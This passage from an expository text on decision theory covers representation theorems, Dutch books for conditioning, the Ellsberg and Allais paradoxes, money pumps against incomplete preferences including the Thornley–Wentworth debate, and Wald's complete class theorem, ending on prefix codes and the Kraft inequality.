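Savage's theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every act, meaning every way of assigning outcomes to states. With ten states and five outcomes there are 5¹⁰ acts, nearly ten million, and his richness axiom requires infinitely many states. Cassese argues that completeness over so many acts is hardly plausible as a description of behaviour, and quotes Robert Aumann's view that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Because the ranking includes every act, utilities must also be bounded. Otherwise, one could construct an act with infinite expected utility.

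Some of these acts are hard to imagine because they are constant, meaning they give the same outcome in every state. One constant act leaves the agent wet in dry weather, and another leaves it dry and unburdened in a downpour. Savage's proof uses constant acts to compare outcomes. They make sense only if an outcome can be equally good in any state and the states themselves have no value. Wallace reports an objection by the philosopher James Joyce, who asks what outcome could make up for the state "the Earth is destroyed".

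Two later theories relax different parts of this. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann proposed one in 1963, and Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed the other in the mid-1960s.

| Theory | What the agent ranks | Demanding assumptions | What the preferences determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | All assignments of outcomes to states | Constant acts; events that divide without limit | One probability function; utilities up to zero and unit |
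| Anscombe–Aumann | All assignments of lotteries to states | Constant acts; some known chances | One probability function; utilities up to zero and unit |
| Jeffrey–Bolker | Propositions | Propositions that divide without limit | Usually a family of different probability and utility functions |

In Anscombe and Aumann's theory, the outcome in each state can itself be a lottery, such as a spin of a roulette wheel. The agent already accepts the wheel's chances, so they can be used to measure its other probabilities, even when there are only two states. If the agent is indifferent between £10 if it rains and a spin with a 0.3 chance of £10, its probability of rain is 0.3. Applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to these mixed acts gives each state its own utility function, and the value of an act is the sum of its utilities across the states. A further axiom requires the agent to rank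 lotteries the same way in every state, so the utility functions must be copies of one function on different scales. Once rescaled to add up to 1, these scales are the agent's probabilities.

Jeffrey dropped the division into acts, states and outcomes. His agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome the news that they were true, and acts are propositions that it can make true. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. States need not be independent of acts, so a student can use "will pass" and "won't pass" as states without concluding that studying is pointless. The theory also doesn't need constant acts.

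In exchange, the preferences usually don't determine unique probabilities. Suppose rain has probability 0.3 and value −7, and dry weather has probability 0.7 and value 3, so the average is 0. We can multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 − V/21, where V is its value, and divide V by the same factor. Rain now has probability 0.4 and value −5.25, and dry weather has probability 0.6 and value 3.5. The average is still 0, and every proposition keeps its place in the ranking, as long as no value reaches 21. If the values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, no such change is possible and the probabilities are unique.

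### Belief and value multiplied together

Savage's theorem gives a unique set of probabilities only if we require each outcome to have the same utility in every state. If utilities may vary with the state, the same preferences fit many other sets of probabilities. In the umbrella example, we can double the probability of rain to 0.6, multiply every utility in rain by 0.5 and multiply every utility in dry weather by 1.75 without changing the expected utility of any act.

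| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original probabilities** | 0.3 | 0.7 | |
| Take the umbrella | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.24 + 0.56 = 0.8 |
| Leave it | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 |
| **Changed probabilities** | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Take the umbrella | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.24 + 0.56 = 0.8 |
| Leave it | 0 | 1.75 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 |

The expected utility of every act is the same as before, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7. An act's expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility in each state, so choices between acts can't reveal the two separately. Savage's axioms also allow the changed version. They require the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in rain and in dry weather, and multiplying utilities by a positive number doesn't change that order.

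The difficulty affects ordinary bets. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a fire this year, and that a pound would be worth twice as much to them after one. They will pay up to about 2p for a ticket that pays £1 if the house burns down. An insurer who reads that price as a probability will conclude that the homeowner puts the chance of a fire at about 2 per cent.

One could use Savage's convention to define "the agent's probability" as 0.3, but Christensen (2001) argues in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* that people ordinarily mean something else by a degree of belief. How strongly someone believes that there is an intruder in the house affects how frightened they feel as well as which bets they would take, and an athlete's lack of confidence can spoil a performance without changing any choice the athlete makes. Christensen also thinks that a being without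 any preferences could still have beliefs. On this view, preferences are only one source of evidence about beliefs, and other sources can help where choices can't. An agent that says rain is unlikely, and is surprised when it comes, probably has a probability of 0.3 for rain rather than 0.6.

Christensen mentions a further problem, due to Lyle Zynda, that remains even if utilities never vary with the state. Preferences that fit coherent probabilities also fit beliefs that break the rules of probability, if the agent combines those beliefs with utilities in a non-standard way. For example, the umbrella agent might believe in rain to degree 0.09 and in dry weather to degree 0.49, and weight each utility by the square root of the belief. The weights would then be 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent would make the same choices as before. The theorem therefore shows that coherent probabilities can represent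 the agent's preferences, but to conclude that its beliefs are coherent, one needs a separate reason to prefer the standard way of combining beliefs with utilities.

### From conditional bets to changes of mind

A Bayesian agent also has to update, but its present preferences about conditional bets do not by themselves give a rule for its future preferences. A conditional bet is called off, and the stake returned, unless some condition holds. Suppose the umbrella agent assigns probability 0.48 to a clear sky this morning and 0.06 to a clear sky followed by rain. Let x be the price it should pay now for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, on condition that the sky is clear. It can build this ticket from two ordinary ones. A ticket that pays 1 if the sky is clear and it rains costs 0.06, and a ticket that refunds x if the sky is not clear costs 0.52x. The total must equal x, so x = 0.06/0.48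 = 0.125, which is the probability of rain given a clear sky.

Savage's sure-thing principle supports the same step for preferences in general. To find out which of two acts the agent prefers given a clear sky, one can make their outcomes the same whenever the sky isn't clear and see which act it prefers. By the principle, it does not matter which shared outcome one uses. But this is the agent's preference before it sees the sky, and Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that nothing follows about what the agent should believe afterwards. As *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* explains, if the agent sees a clear sky and adopts new probabilities that it did not get by conditioning, no set of bets at the new prices guarantees it a loss.

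David Lewis found a way to exploit such an agent over time if it decides in advance how to change its probabilities. Suppose it plans to raise its probability of rain to 0.9 if the sky is clear. Before it looks, a bookmaker buys the conditional ticket on rain from it for 0.125 and sells it a ticket that pays 0.775 if the sky is clear, for 0.48 × 0.775 = 0.372. The agent finds both prices fair. If the sky is clear, the bookmaker sells it an ordinary ticket on rain at the agent's new price of 0.9. The two rain tickets cancel, leaving the agent with a loss of 0.775, which the payout from the clear-sky ticket covers. If the sky isn't clear, the conditional ticket is cancelled and the clear-sky ticket pays nothing. Either way, the agent loses the 0.372 it paid for the clear-sky ticket. If it had planned to lower its probability below 0.125 instead, the bookmaker would have reversed the two bets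 on rain and sold it a clear-sky ticket paying the difference between 0.125 and the planned probability. Brian Skyrms later proved the converse, that an agent that conditions is safe from this kind of strategy.

*Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) states the rule that this argument supports. If an agent will learn exactly one member of a partition (a set of propositions of which exactly one is true), it should plan to condition on whichever it learns, as long as that proposition has a probability above zero. The rule is about plans, and the argument doesn't extend to an agent that has no plan and changes its mind unpredictably, because the bookmaker can't know beforehand which bets to place.

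Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, shows that conditioning can lead to a Dutch book if the things an agent might learn overlap, and so don't form a partition. Suppose rain, cloud and sun each have probability 1/3, and a friend is about to tell the agent either that it isn't sunny or that it isn't raining. Whichever the agent hears, conditioning on it raises the probability of cloud to 1/2. A bookmaker can buy a ticket on cloud from the agent for 33p now and sell it back for 50p afterwards. The agent can avoid this by conditioning instead on the fact that its friend said "it isn't sunny". If the friend tosses a fair coin to decide what to say when it is cloudy, the probability of cloud given that remark is still 1/3. But this assumes that the agent's possibilities include facts about what it learns, and Gallow allows for agents whose possibilities leave them out.

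A more general worry is that a similar argument supports the Reflection Principle, which many people reject. According to this principle, if an agent supposes that its future probability for something will be r, its present probability on that supposition must also be r. A bookmaker can exploit anyone who violates the principle. But suppose a man had spaghetti last night, eats it about one night in ten, and expects to forget this meal within a year. He should be almost certain now that he had spaghetti, even on the supposition that next year he will put the probability at 0.1. Someone who has taken a drug that will make them believe they can fly has even less reason to defer to their future self. Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate the argument for Reflection from the argument for conditioning. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects the test on the ground that its standard for coherence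 is too strict.

Another argument for planning to condition involves no bookmaker. If the umbrella agent plans to condition on what it sees, it will leave the umbrella when the sky is clear and take it otherwise. By its present probabilities, this plan has an expected utility of 0.42 × 1 + 0.52 × 0.8 = 0.836. If it plans to jump to 0.9 on seeing a clear sky, it will take the umbrella every time, for an expected utility of 0.8. For any decision the agent might face after learning which member of a partition is true, no plan has a higher expected utility, by its present probabilities, than conditioning. This argument avoids the oddities of betting, but it assumes that the agent already maximises expected utility, and like the betting argument, it concerns the choice of a plan.

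Some observations do not make anything certain. Through a dirty window, the agent might become 90 per cent confident that the sky is clear. Jeffrey proposed that it should then keep its conditional probabilities fixed and average them, weighted by its new confidence. Its probability of rain is 0.125 given a clear sky and 0.24/0.52, or about 0.46, otherwise, so the new probability is 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.46, or about 0.16. Brad Armendt constructed a Dutch book against agents that plan to update in any other way, with the same limits as Lewis's.

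### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that challenge the idea that preferences reveal a single probability for every event. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball at random, and each bet pays £100 if the ball is one of the colours shown for that bet.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0–60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
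|---|---|---|---|
| Red | £100 | £0 | £0 |
| Black | £0 | £100 | £0 |
| Red or yellow | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| Black or yellow | £0 | £100 | £100 |

Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". If they are maximising expected utility, the first preference means that they think red more probable than black. The second means the opposite, since both of the combined bets win on yellow, so no probabilities fit both choices. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because yellow pays the same on both bets within each pair, and the pairs differ only in whether it pays £100 or nothing.

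People seem to want a known chance of winning. The chance is exactly 1/3 with red and exactly 2/3 with "black or yellow", while the chances with the alternatives depend on an unknown mixture. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved a representation theorem for this attitude in 1989. Their agent has a set of probability functions and judges each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. If the set allows any proportion of black balls, and £100 has utility 1, red scores 1/3 and black scores 0, while "black or yellow" scores 2/3 and "red or yellow" scores only 1/3, so the agent makes both of Ellsberg's choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler worked with Anscombe and Aumann's acts and weakened independence so that it applies only to mixing with a constant act. They also assumed that the agent never dislikes hedging between acts it finds equally good. Cassese derives the same rule from a weaker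 form of coherence and interprets the weakening as an aversion to complex gambles.

A defender of the single probability can reply that the agent has no more reason to expect black than yellow, so it should give each a probability of 1/3 and be indifferent within each pair of bets. On this view, strictly preferring the known chances is a mistake. People who suspect that the experimenter filled the urn to make them lose may have a better excuse. But they must then think that the contents depend on which bet they choose, in which case the colours aren't states in Savage's sense.

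Howard Raiffa suggested a way to show the mistake. If someone tosses a fair coin and bets on black for heads and yellow for tails, their chance of winning is exactly 1/3 whatever the mixture, the same as for a bet on red. Anyone free to choose between black and yellow can therefore remove the ambiguity with a coin. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent agrees that the coin helps, because it likes hedging. But it can still prefer red to black when it can't bet on yellow, so Raiffa's argument does not show that its preferences are contradictory.

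New information creates a harder problem for the multiple-prior agent. Before the draw, it prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Suppose it will learn whether the ball is yellow and may then switch bets. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the agent conditions every probability function in its set, and the probability of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1, while that of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The agent compares bets by their lowest probabilities, so it now wants to switch to "red or yellow", the bet it liked less at the start. Yet it already knew then that it would want to switch whenever switching could matter. An agent with a single probability function that updates by conditioning never reverses its plan in this way. The multiple-prior agent can avoid the reversal by keeping its original bet, but then it holds a bet on black when it would rather have one on red.

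## Must an agent that avoids dominated choices maximise expected utility?

A representation theorem shows how to describe an agent that satisfies certain axioms, but not why an agent should satisfy them. The usual argument for satisfying them is that violating an axiom leads to dominated strategies. This argument works well against cyclic preferences, but it needs further assumptions about how agents treat their past choices and plans to work against violations of independence and completeness. An agent that rejects those assumptions can avoid dominated strategies without maximising expected utility.

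### A pump that foresight does not stop

Suppose a customer ranks umbrellas by size, lightness and looks, and prefers whichever of two umbrellas wins on at least two of the three.

| | Size | Lightness | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf umbrella | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Walking-stick umbrella | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Folding umbrella | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

The customer prefers the golf umbrella to the walking-stick umbrella, the walking-stick umbrella to the folding one, and the folding one to the golf umbrella. Suppose they would pay up to £2 for each swap to an umbrella they prefer. A dealer can charge them £1 a swap until they are back with the umbrella they started with, but not if they foresee the whole series of swaps.

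In 2020 the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a money pump that works even on someone who knows every offer in advance. Suppose the customer owns the golf umbrella. The dealer will offer to swap it for the walking-stick umbrella tomorrow, for free. If the customer refuses, the dealer will offer to swap it for the folding umbrella the day after, also for free. The customer can pay £1 today to cancel both offers.

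The customer reasons backwards. On the last day they would accept the folding umbrella, because they prefer it to the golf umbrella. So tomorrow they would be choosing between the walking-stick umbrella and the folding one, and would take the walking-stick. Today, then, they can either pay £1 and keep the golf umbrella or end up with the walking-stick. They pay, because the golf umbrella is worth £2 more to them. But they could have kept it for nothing by refusing both offers.

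The customer can't escape by choosing the best plan today and sticking to it, because no plan is best. All three umbrellas are available for free, and for each one, the customer prefers one of the others.

### Allais's choices and the independence axiom

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices that many people make and that no utility function fits. Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

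| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain million | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| Small risk | £0 | £5m | £1m |
| 11% chance of £1m | £1m | £1m | £0 |
| 10% chance of £5m | £0 | £5m | £0 |

Many people prefer a certain £1m to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of £5m, an 89 per cent chance of £1m and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5m to an 11 per cent chance of £1m. Let £0 have utility 0, £5m utility 1 and £1m utility m. The first preference requires m > 0.1 + 0.89m, so m must be more than 10/11. The second requires 0.1 > 0.11m, so m must be less than 10/11. The choices also violate independence. If the prizes are assigned to 100 equally likely tickets, the two options in each pair can pay the same on tickets 12–100, £1m in the first pair and nothing in the second. Under independence, changing that shared payment should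 not reverse the preference.

Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends independence with sequences of choices. An argument of this kind applies to Allais's case. Tickets 12–100 pay nothing. If one of tickets 1–11 is drawn, the player learns only that, and then chooses between £1m and a gamble that pays £5m unless the ticket is number 1. A player who likes certainty will take the million and, foreseeing this, treats waiting as an 11 per cent chance of £1m. They prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5m, and will pay, say, £100 before the draw to secure it. But waiting and then taking the gamble would have given them the same chance for free, leaving them £100 better off whichever ticket was drawn.

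A player who would take the gamble after the draw can lose £100 in a different game, where tickets 12–100 pay £1m. Waiting would expose this player to the small risk, because they would then gamble, so they pay £100 before the draw to lock in the certain £1m. They could have had the same £1m for free by waiting and then turning down the gamble.

In 1990, Edward McClennen defended a solution he called resolute choice. A resolute player picks the best plan before the draw and carries it out. In the first game, they wait, take the gamble if the draw is favourable, and so have their 10 per cent chance of £5m without paying. Unlike the umbrella customer, they can rank their plans and find a best one. But after a favourable draw, they must take the gamble even though they would then rather have the million.

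Gustafsson rejects resolute choice because he holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. He calls this principle decision-tree separability, and it implies that tickets 12–100 stop mattering once the draw has excluded them. Separability is close to independence, which the pump is meant to prove. Both require the player to ignore those tickets, separability after the draw and independence before it. Someone who rejects independence because the other tickets matter therefore has a reason to reject separability too. The pump shows that Allais's preferences conflict with separability, but a person can resolve the conflict by giving up either one.

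Continuity is even harder to defend by appeal to sure losses. The agent with the irreplaceable manuscript violates only this axiom. It ranks one plan above another whenever the first is at least as good in every state and better in one. So if it chooses the plan it ranks highest, it avoids dominated strategies without maximising expected utility.

### Preferential gaps

Much of the dispute over completeness took place on LessWrong, a forum where people discussing AI often cite "coherence theorems" as a reason to expect advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argued that none of these theorems shows that every agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy.

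The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Jeffrey and Bolker show that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. They do not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. The same is true of a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which derives the rules of probability from conditions on degrees of belief. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley traces the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who ignored completeness and so treated the absence of cycles as transitivity. Omohundro based his case for the independence axiom on an argument by the economist Jerry Green, who had claimed to offer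 "only a qualified bolstering" of it.

Several commenters objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is obviously a coherence theorem in some sense. Thornley didn't mind how they used the term. He said the argument about AI needs a theorem linking every departure from expected utility maximisation to a dominated strategy, and that nobody had proved one.

An agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always chooses something when it has to. If it has no strict preference between two options, it may be indifferent, or it may have a preferential gap, meaning that it finds neither option at least as good as the other. Adding a small bonus to one option can distinguish the two cases. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains $11. Someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may be just as undecided between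 the album and the egg plus $1. If so, they have a gap, and no utility function fits their preferences, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus $1, although they prefer the egg plus $1 to the egg alone.

### Remembering what one turned down

Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against agents with gaps in their preferences in 1997. The egg's owner can swap it for the album, then pay $1 to swap the album back for the egg. They have no preference against either swap, so they may accept both and end up $1 poorer. But they can also refuse either swap without acting against any preference, unlike the umbrella customer, whose preferences required each choice.

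Thornley proposes a rule that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. This guarantees that the owner will not accept both trades. Once they have given up the egg for the album, they can't trade the album for the egg less $1, so they keep the album.

He also proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against a preference, if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X to reach a choice between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. If Z were worse than Y, the rule would force a bad choice. But Z would then also be worse than X, by transitivity, and an agent that foresaw a choice between two options worse than X would have taken X. The owner of the egg therefore uses their memory only to choose between options when they prefer neither, whereas a resolute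 player in Allais's game has to take a gamble when they would rather have the million.

Gustafsson has a stronger pump, in which an agent's preferences compel it to lose. It also relies on separability. Once the original egg is gone, he argues, taking the egg less $1 can't be irrational, because the owner doesn't prefer the album to it. But accepting both swaps is irrational, so the first swap must be the mistake. He concludes that an agent must refuse such first swaps, and builds his pump on that requirement. Thornley replies that an agent that follows his rule lets past options affect later choices, so we can't use the argument to predict what it will do. In a footnote to *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against cyclic ones.

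After a commenter pointed out a problem with the rule, Thornley restricted it to cases where the agent has learned nothing relevant since turning down the earlier option. Suppose an agent turns down a modest prize for a lottery ticket that it prefers, and the ticket wins nothing. If someone then offers the agent the modest prize less $1, the original rule forbids accepting, even though the offer is better than nothing.

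Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a more general result. At each point, his agent considers the plans its preferences allow and excludes any that were strictly worse than a plan available earlier. Its preferences needn't be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle with a strict preference. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that this condition is enough for rationality. Petersen shows that his agent never ends up with a plan that another available plan dominates. If the agent makes a new plan at every step, the proof requires that the probabilities of events don't depend on what it plans to do afterwards. The proof doesn't need this restriction if the agent works backwards from its own predicted choices. But an agent that works backwards without remembering earlier plans, comparing only the options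 in front of it, can still end up worse off.

Remembering past choices may also gradually fill in the gaps in the agent's preferences. Once the owner has turned down the album for the egg, they have to act as if they preferred the egg to the album minus $1. Thornley concedes that after enough varied choices an agent would act as if its preferences were complete, though this might take a very long time or never happen. Petersen compares an agent that foresees its options to a mule between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have set off for the hay. A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that such an agent still fills all the gaps, only at its first step. For options the agent did not foresee, Petersen proves a limit on how many gaps the rule can fill.

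### A committee that gains from a contract

One can also picture an agent with gaps as a committee. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth described a group whose members each maximise a utility function and can veto any trade. The group trades only when every member gains, so nobody can money-pump it, but its preferences are incomplete. Wentworth returned to the question after Thornley suggested that preferential gaps could help in designing AI systems that don't resist being shut down, and he changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that such a group can do better by its own standards if it completes its preferences.

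Their example is a pizza that David and John have to share. These are their utilities for three of the toppings:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they have a 1/4 chance of getting a mushroom pizza and an offer to swap it for anchovy, and a 3/4 chance of getting an anchovy pizza and an offer to swap it for pepperoni. Because of their vetoes, they always keep the pizza they get.

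If both give up their vetoes, John gains but David loses, because David gives up anchovy more often than he gets it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 1/3. They then have anchovy 3/4 of the time, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time.

| Arrangement | David's average utility | John's average utility |
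|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Randomised contract | 2.75 | 1.5 |

Both do better with the randomised contract than with their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract is available whenever a group prefers one option to another and has no preference between some third option and either of them. If no such three options exist, they show that a utility function represents the group's preferences. They conclude that groups and agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to fill them.

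In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto rule, which looks only one trade ahead. He proposed a rule called Caprice, under which an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one, and chooses freely among the rest. A committee that follows Caprice, and knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, will not stay with mushroom. A designer with foresight who sets the preferences of an agent without foresight may well want to fill in the gaps, but Thornley thinks it is a different claim that the agent would fill them in itself.

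Wentworth objected that agents rarely know in advance which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered by letting the agent compare lotteries. Suppose the committee has a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, with a 40 per cent chance of a later offer to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. If it would accept that later offer, the first swap raises David's average from 1 to 2.6 but lowers John's from 2 to 1.8, so Caprice allows the committee to accept or refuse. If the chance is 60 per cent, the first swap raises John's average too, to 2.2, so the committee must accept.

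One commenter thought that refusing was a dominated choice even at 40 per cent, because the committee would end up with either pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom, or anchovy, which it doesn't think worse. But this standard leads to a cycle, as an example from Francis and Gustafsson shows when we put it in terms of pizza:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | pepperoni | anchovy | mushroom |
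| Blue | mushroom | pepperoni | anchovy |
| Green | anchovy | mushroom | pepperoni |

The red gamble gives a better pizza than the blue one in state 1, and the committee has no preference between their results in the other two states. By the commenter's standard, the committee should therefore prefer red to blue and, by the same reasoning, blue to green and green to red. If each state has probability 1/3, all three gambles give the same chance of each pizza.

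Francis and Gustafsson also describe a case where comparing results state by state misses an improvement. Suppose someone has a preferential gap between careers in law and poetry. One gamble gives them law if a coin lands heads and poetry if it lands tails. A second gives them poetry on heads and law on tails, with $1 more in salary either way. However the coin lands, they won't prefer the second gamble's result, because it is a different career with only $1 more. But the second gamble offers the same chance of each career at higher pay, and Francis and Gustafsson argue that a rational person must prefer it. Caprice also ranks the second gamble higher, because it has higher expected utility on every utility function that values the extra dollar.

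Contracts can also fail for practical reasons, such as when David and John disagree about how likely each offer is or find a contract too expensive to draw up. Another commenter imagined the two men on a desert island with a rescue boat that has room for only one. Neither would agree to be left behind in return for a better deal later, because he would be dead by then. Wentworth replied that if a trade can never happen, a committee neither gains nor loses by adding a preference about it. Thornley concedes that an agent has no obvious reason to protect the gaps in its preferences, since filling one will not make it choose anything that it now thinks worse.

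### Acts as points and priors as slopes

In the 1940s Abraham Wald proved a theorem that lets us derive probabilities from the avoidance of dominated choices. Suppose the agent that is deciding whether to take an umbrella can also wear a waterproof coat. We can plot each act as a point on a graph, with its utility in rain on one axis and its utility in dry weather on the other.

| Act | Rain | Dry |
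|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Leave it | 0 | 1 |
| Wear the coat | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Neither of the other acts dominates the coat, since taking the umbrella is worse in dry weather and leaving it is worse in rain. But the agent could also toss a fair coin and take the umbrella on heads. This mixture dominates the coat because its average utility is 0.4 in rain, which is better than the coat's, and 0.9 in dry weather, which is equal to the coat's.

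The coat is also not the best act under any prior, meaning any probability of rain the agent might start with. If that probability is p, the coat's expected utility is 0.9 − 0.6p. It beats the umbrella only if p is below 1/6, and beats leaving the umbrella only if p is above 1/4. If the coat's utility in rain were 0.5 instead of 0.3, no mixture would dominate it, and it would be the best act for any p between 1/6 and 1/4.

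The complete class theorem generalises this. With finitely many states and acts, and with mixtures allowed, an act is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. To prove this geometrically, note that the acts and their mixtures form a convex shape, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If an act is undominated, the shape contains no point above it, to its right, or both. We can therefore draw a straight line through the act with the whole shape on or below it.

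The slope of this line gives the prior. All acts with the same expected utility lie on a line p × rain + (1 − p) × dry = constant, which has slope −p/(1 − p) if rain is on the horizontal axis. The line from "leave it" at (0, 1) to "take the umbrella" at (0.8, 0.8) has slope −1/4, so the agent is indifferent between the two acts when p = 0.2. If the line through an act is flat or vertical, one of the states has probability zero. With finitely many acts the shape has corners, so we can always tilt the line slightly to make both probabilities positive.

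The theorem also applies to policies. If the agent can look at the sky before acting, each policy has an average utility in rain and another in dry weather, so it is also a point on the graph. An undominated policy maximises expected utility for some prior, so after each observation it selects an act that is best under that prior conditioned on the observation. The agent therefore chooses as if it updated like a Bayesian, even if it never calculates a probability.

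The theorem assumes much of what makes an agent Bayesian. The utilities are given, and the agent values a mixture at the average utility of its parts, so it satisfies independence for lotteries with known chances. Mixtures must also be available. Without them, no act would dominate the original coat, yet the coat would not be the best act under any prior.

The prior can also differ from one decision to the next. Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices prefers a bet on red to one on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". Each choice is best for some prior, but no single prior strictly favours both. A bookmaker can exploit this by offering both pairs on the same draw. Suppose the person starts with the bets on black and on "red or yellow", and pays a penny for each swap they want. They then hold the bets on red and on "black or yellow", which together pay exactly £100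 whatever colour comes up. The original bets did too, so they have paid 2p for nothing. To avoid this, they need to consider the two bets together, which they can do without having a single prior for every occasion.

The same geometry applies to the dispute about committees if we plot David's and John's average utilities in place of the utilities in rain and dry weather. An undominated policy then maximises a weighted sum of the two. The randomised contract does so when David's weight is 2/3 and John's is 1/3, but keeping both vetoes does not maximise the sum for any weights. Within one decision problem, a committee that avoids dominated policies therefore acts as if it had a single utility function, but it need not use the same weights in the next problem.

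This helps explain why commenters on *Why Not Subagents?* disagreed about whether an agent that follows Caprice looks any different from a maximiser. Thornley pointed out that a Caprice agent might swap the egg for the album, swap back, and then refuse the album plus $1. A maximiser that made the first two swaps out of indifference would accept that last offer. His opponent replied that a maximiser that liked the egg best could also have made those swaps, as a roundabout way of keeping it. Any one series of choices fits some utility function, so to tell the two apart, we need to know what the agent would have done in other situations.

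### A game with infinitely many states

The post *Let's look for coherence theorems* tests the claim that any strategy that fails to maximise expected utility is dominated. Its counterexample is a game with a hidden whole number. The player can name a number or refuse to play. They lose if they name the hidden number and win if they name any other, while refusing leaves them as they were. Refusing is undominated because any number the player names could be the hidden one, in which case refusing would have been better.

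But refusing doesn't maximise expected utility for any prior. Suppose winning is worth G more than refusing, and losing is worth L less. If the player names a number with probability q of being the hidden one, their expected gain is G − (G + L)q. Infinitely many probabilities can't add up to 1 unless some are as small as we like. So however large L is and however small G is, there is a number whose q is small enough to make playing better than refusing.

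With finitely many numbers, the same argument fails, because a large enough L would make refusing the best act. But the game also departs from Wald's other conditions, since its outcomes are only ranked and the player can't randomise. If we fix G and L and allow randomising, refusing becomes dominated. For example, if losing is nine times as bad as winning is good, a player who picks at random from eleven numbers loses at most one time in eleven, and so gains on average whatever the hidden number is.

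A small change to the game gives a counterexample that depends only on there being infinitely many states. Suppose the player wins 1 if they name a number at least as large as the hidden one, and loses 1 otherwise. Under any standard prior, some number is large enough to win more than half the time, so refusing is never best. But refusing is undominated, even though the utilities are given and the player can randomise. However the player picks a number at random, some hidden numbers are so large that the player would almost always name a smaller one and lose. De Finetti also allowed priors that give each whole number probability zero but give all of them together probability 1. Under such a prior, any number the player names is too small with probability 1, so refusing is best.

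## How does seeking short codes lead to probabilities and Bayesian updating?

Arguments from dominated choices start with an agent that already has preferences or utilities. Description length can lead to probabilities without assuming either. The derivation requires only a diarist who wants to record the weather in as few bits as possible and a reader who must be able to recover the record.

### Why short codewords are scarce

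Suppose the diarist writes one codeword a day, with no spaces between them. The reader can tell where each one ends if no codeword is the beginning of another. A code with this property is called a prefix code. With 0 for sun, 10 for cloud and 11 for rain, the only way to read 01011 is "sun, cloud, rain". If the codeword for rain were 01, then 010 could mean "sun, cloud" or "rain, sun". Requiring a prefix code never forces the diarist to use longer codewords. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* notes that for any code whose messages can be split into codewords in only one way, there is a prefix code with codewords of the same lengths.

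If L(x) is the length of the codeword for item x, every prefix code satisfies the Kraft inequality:

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1.

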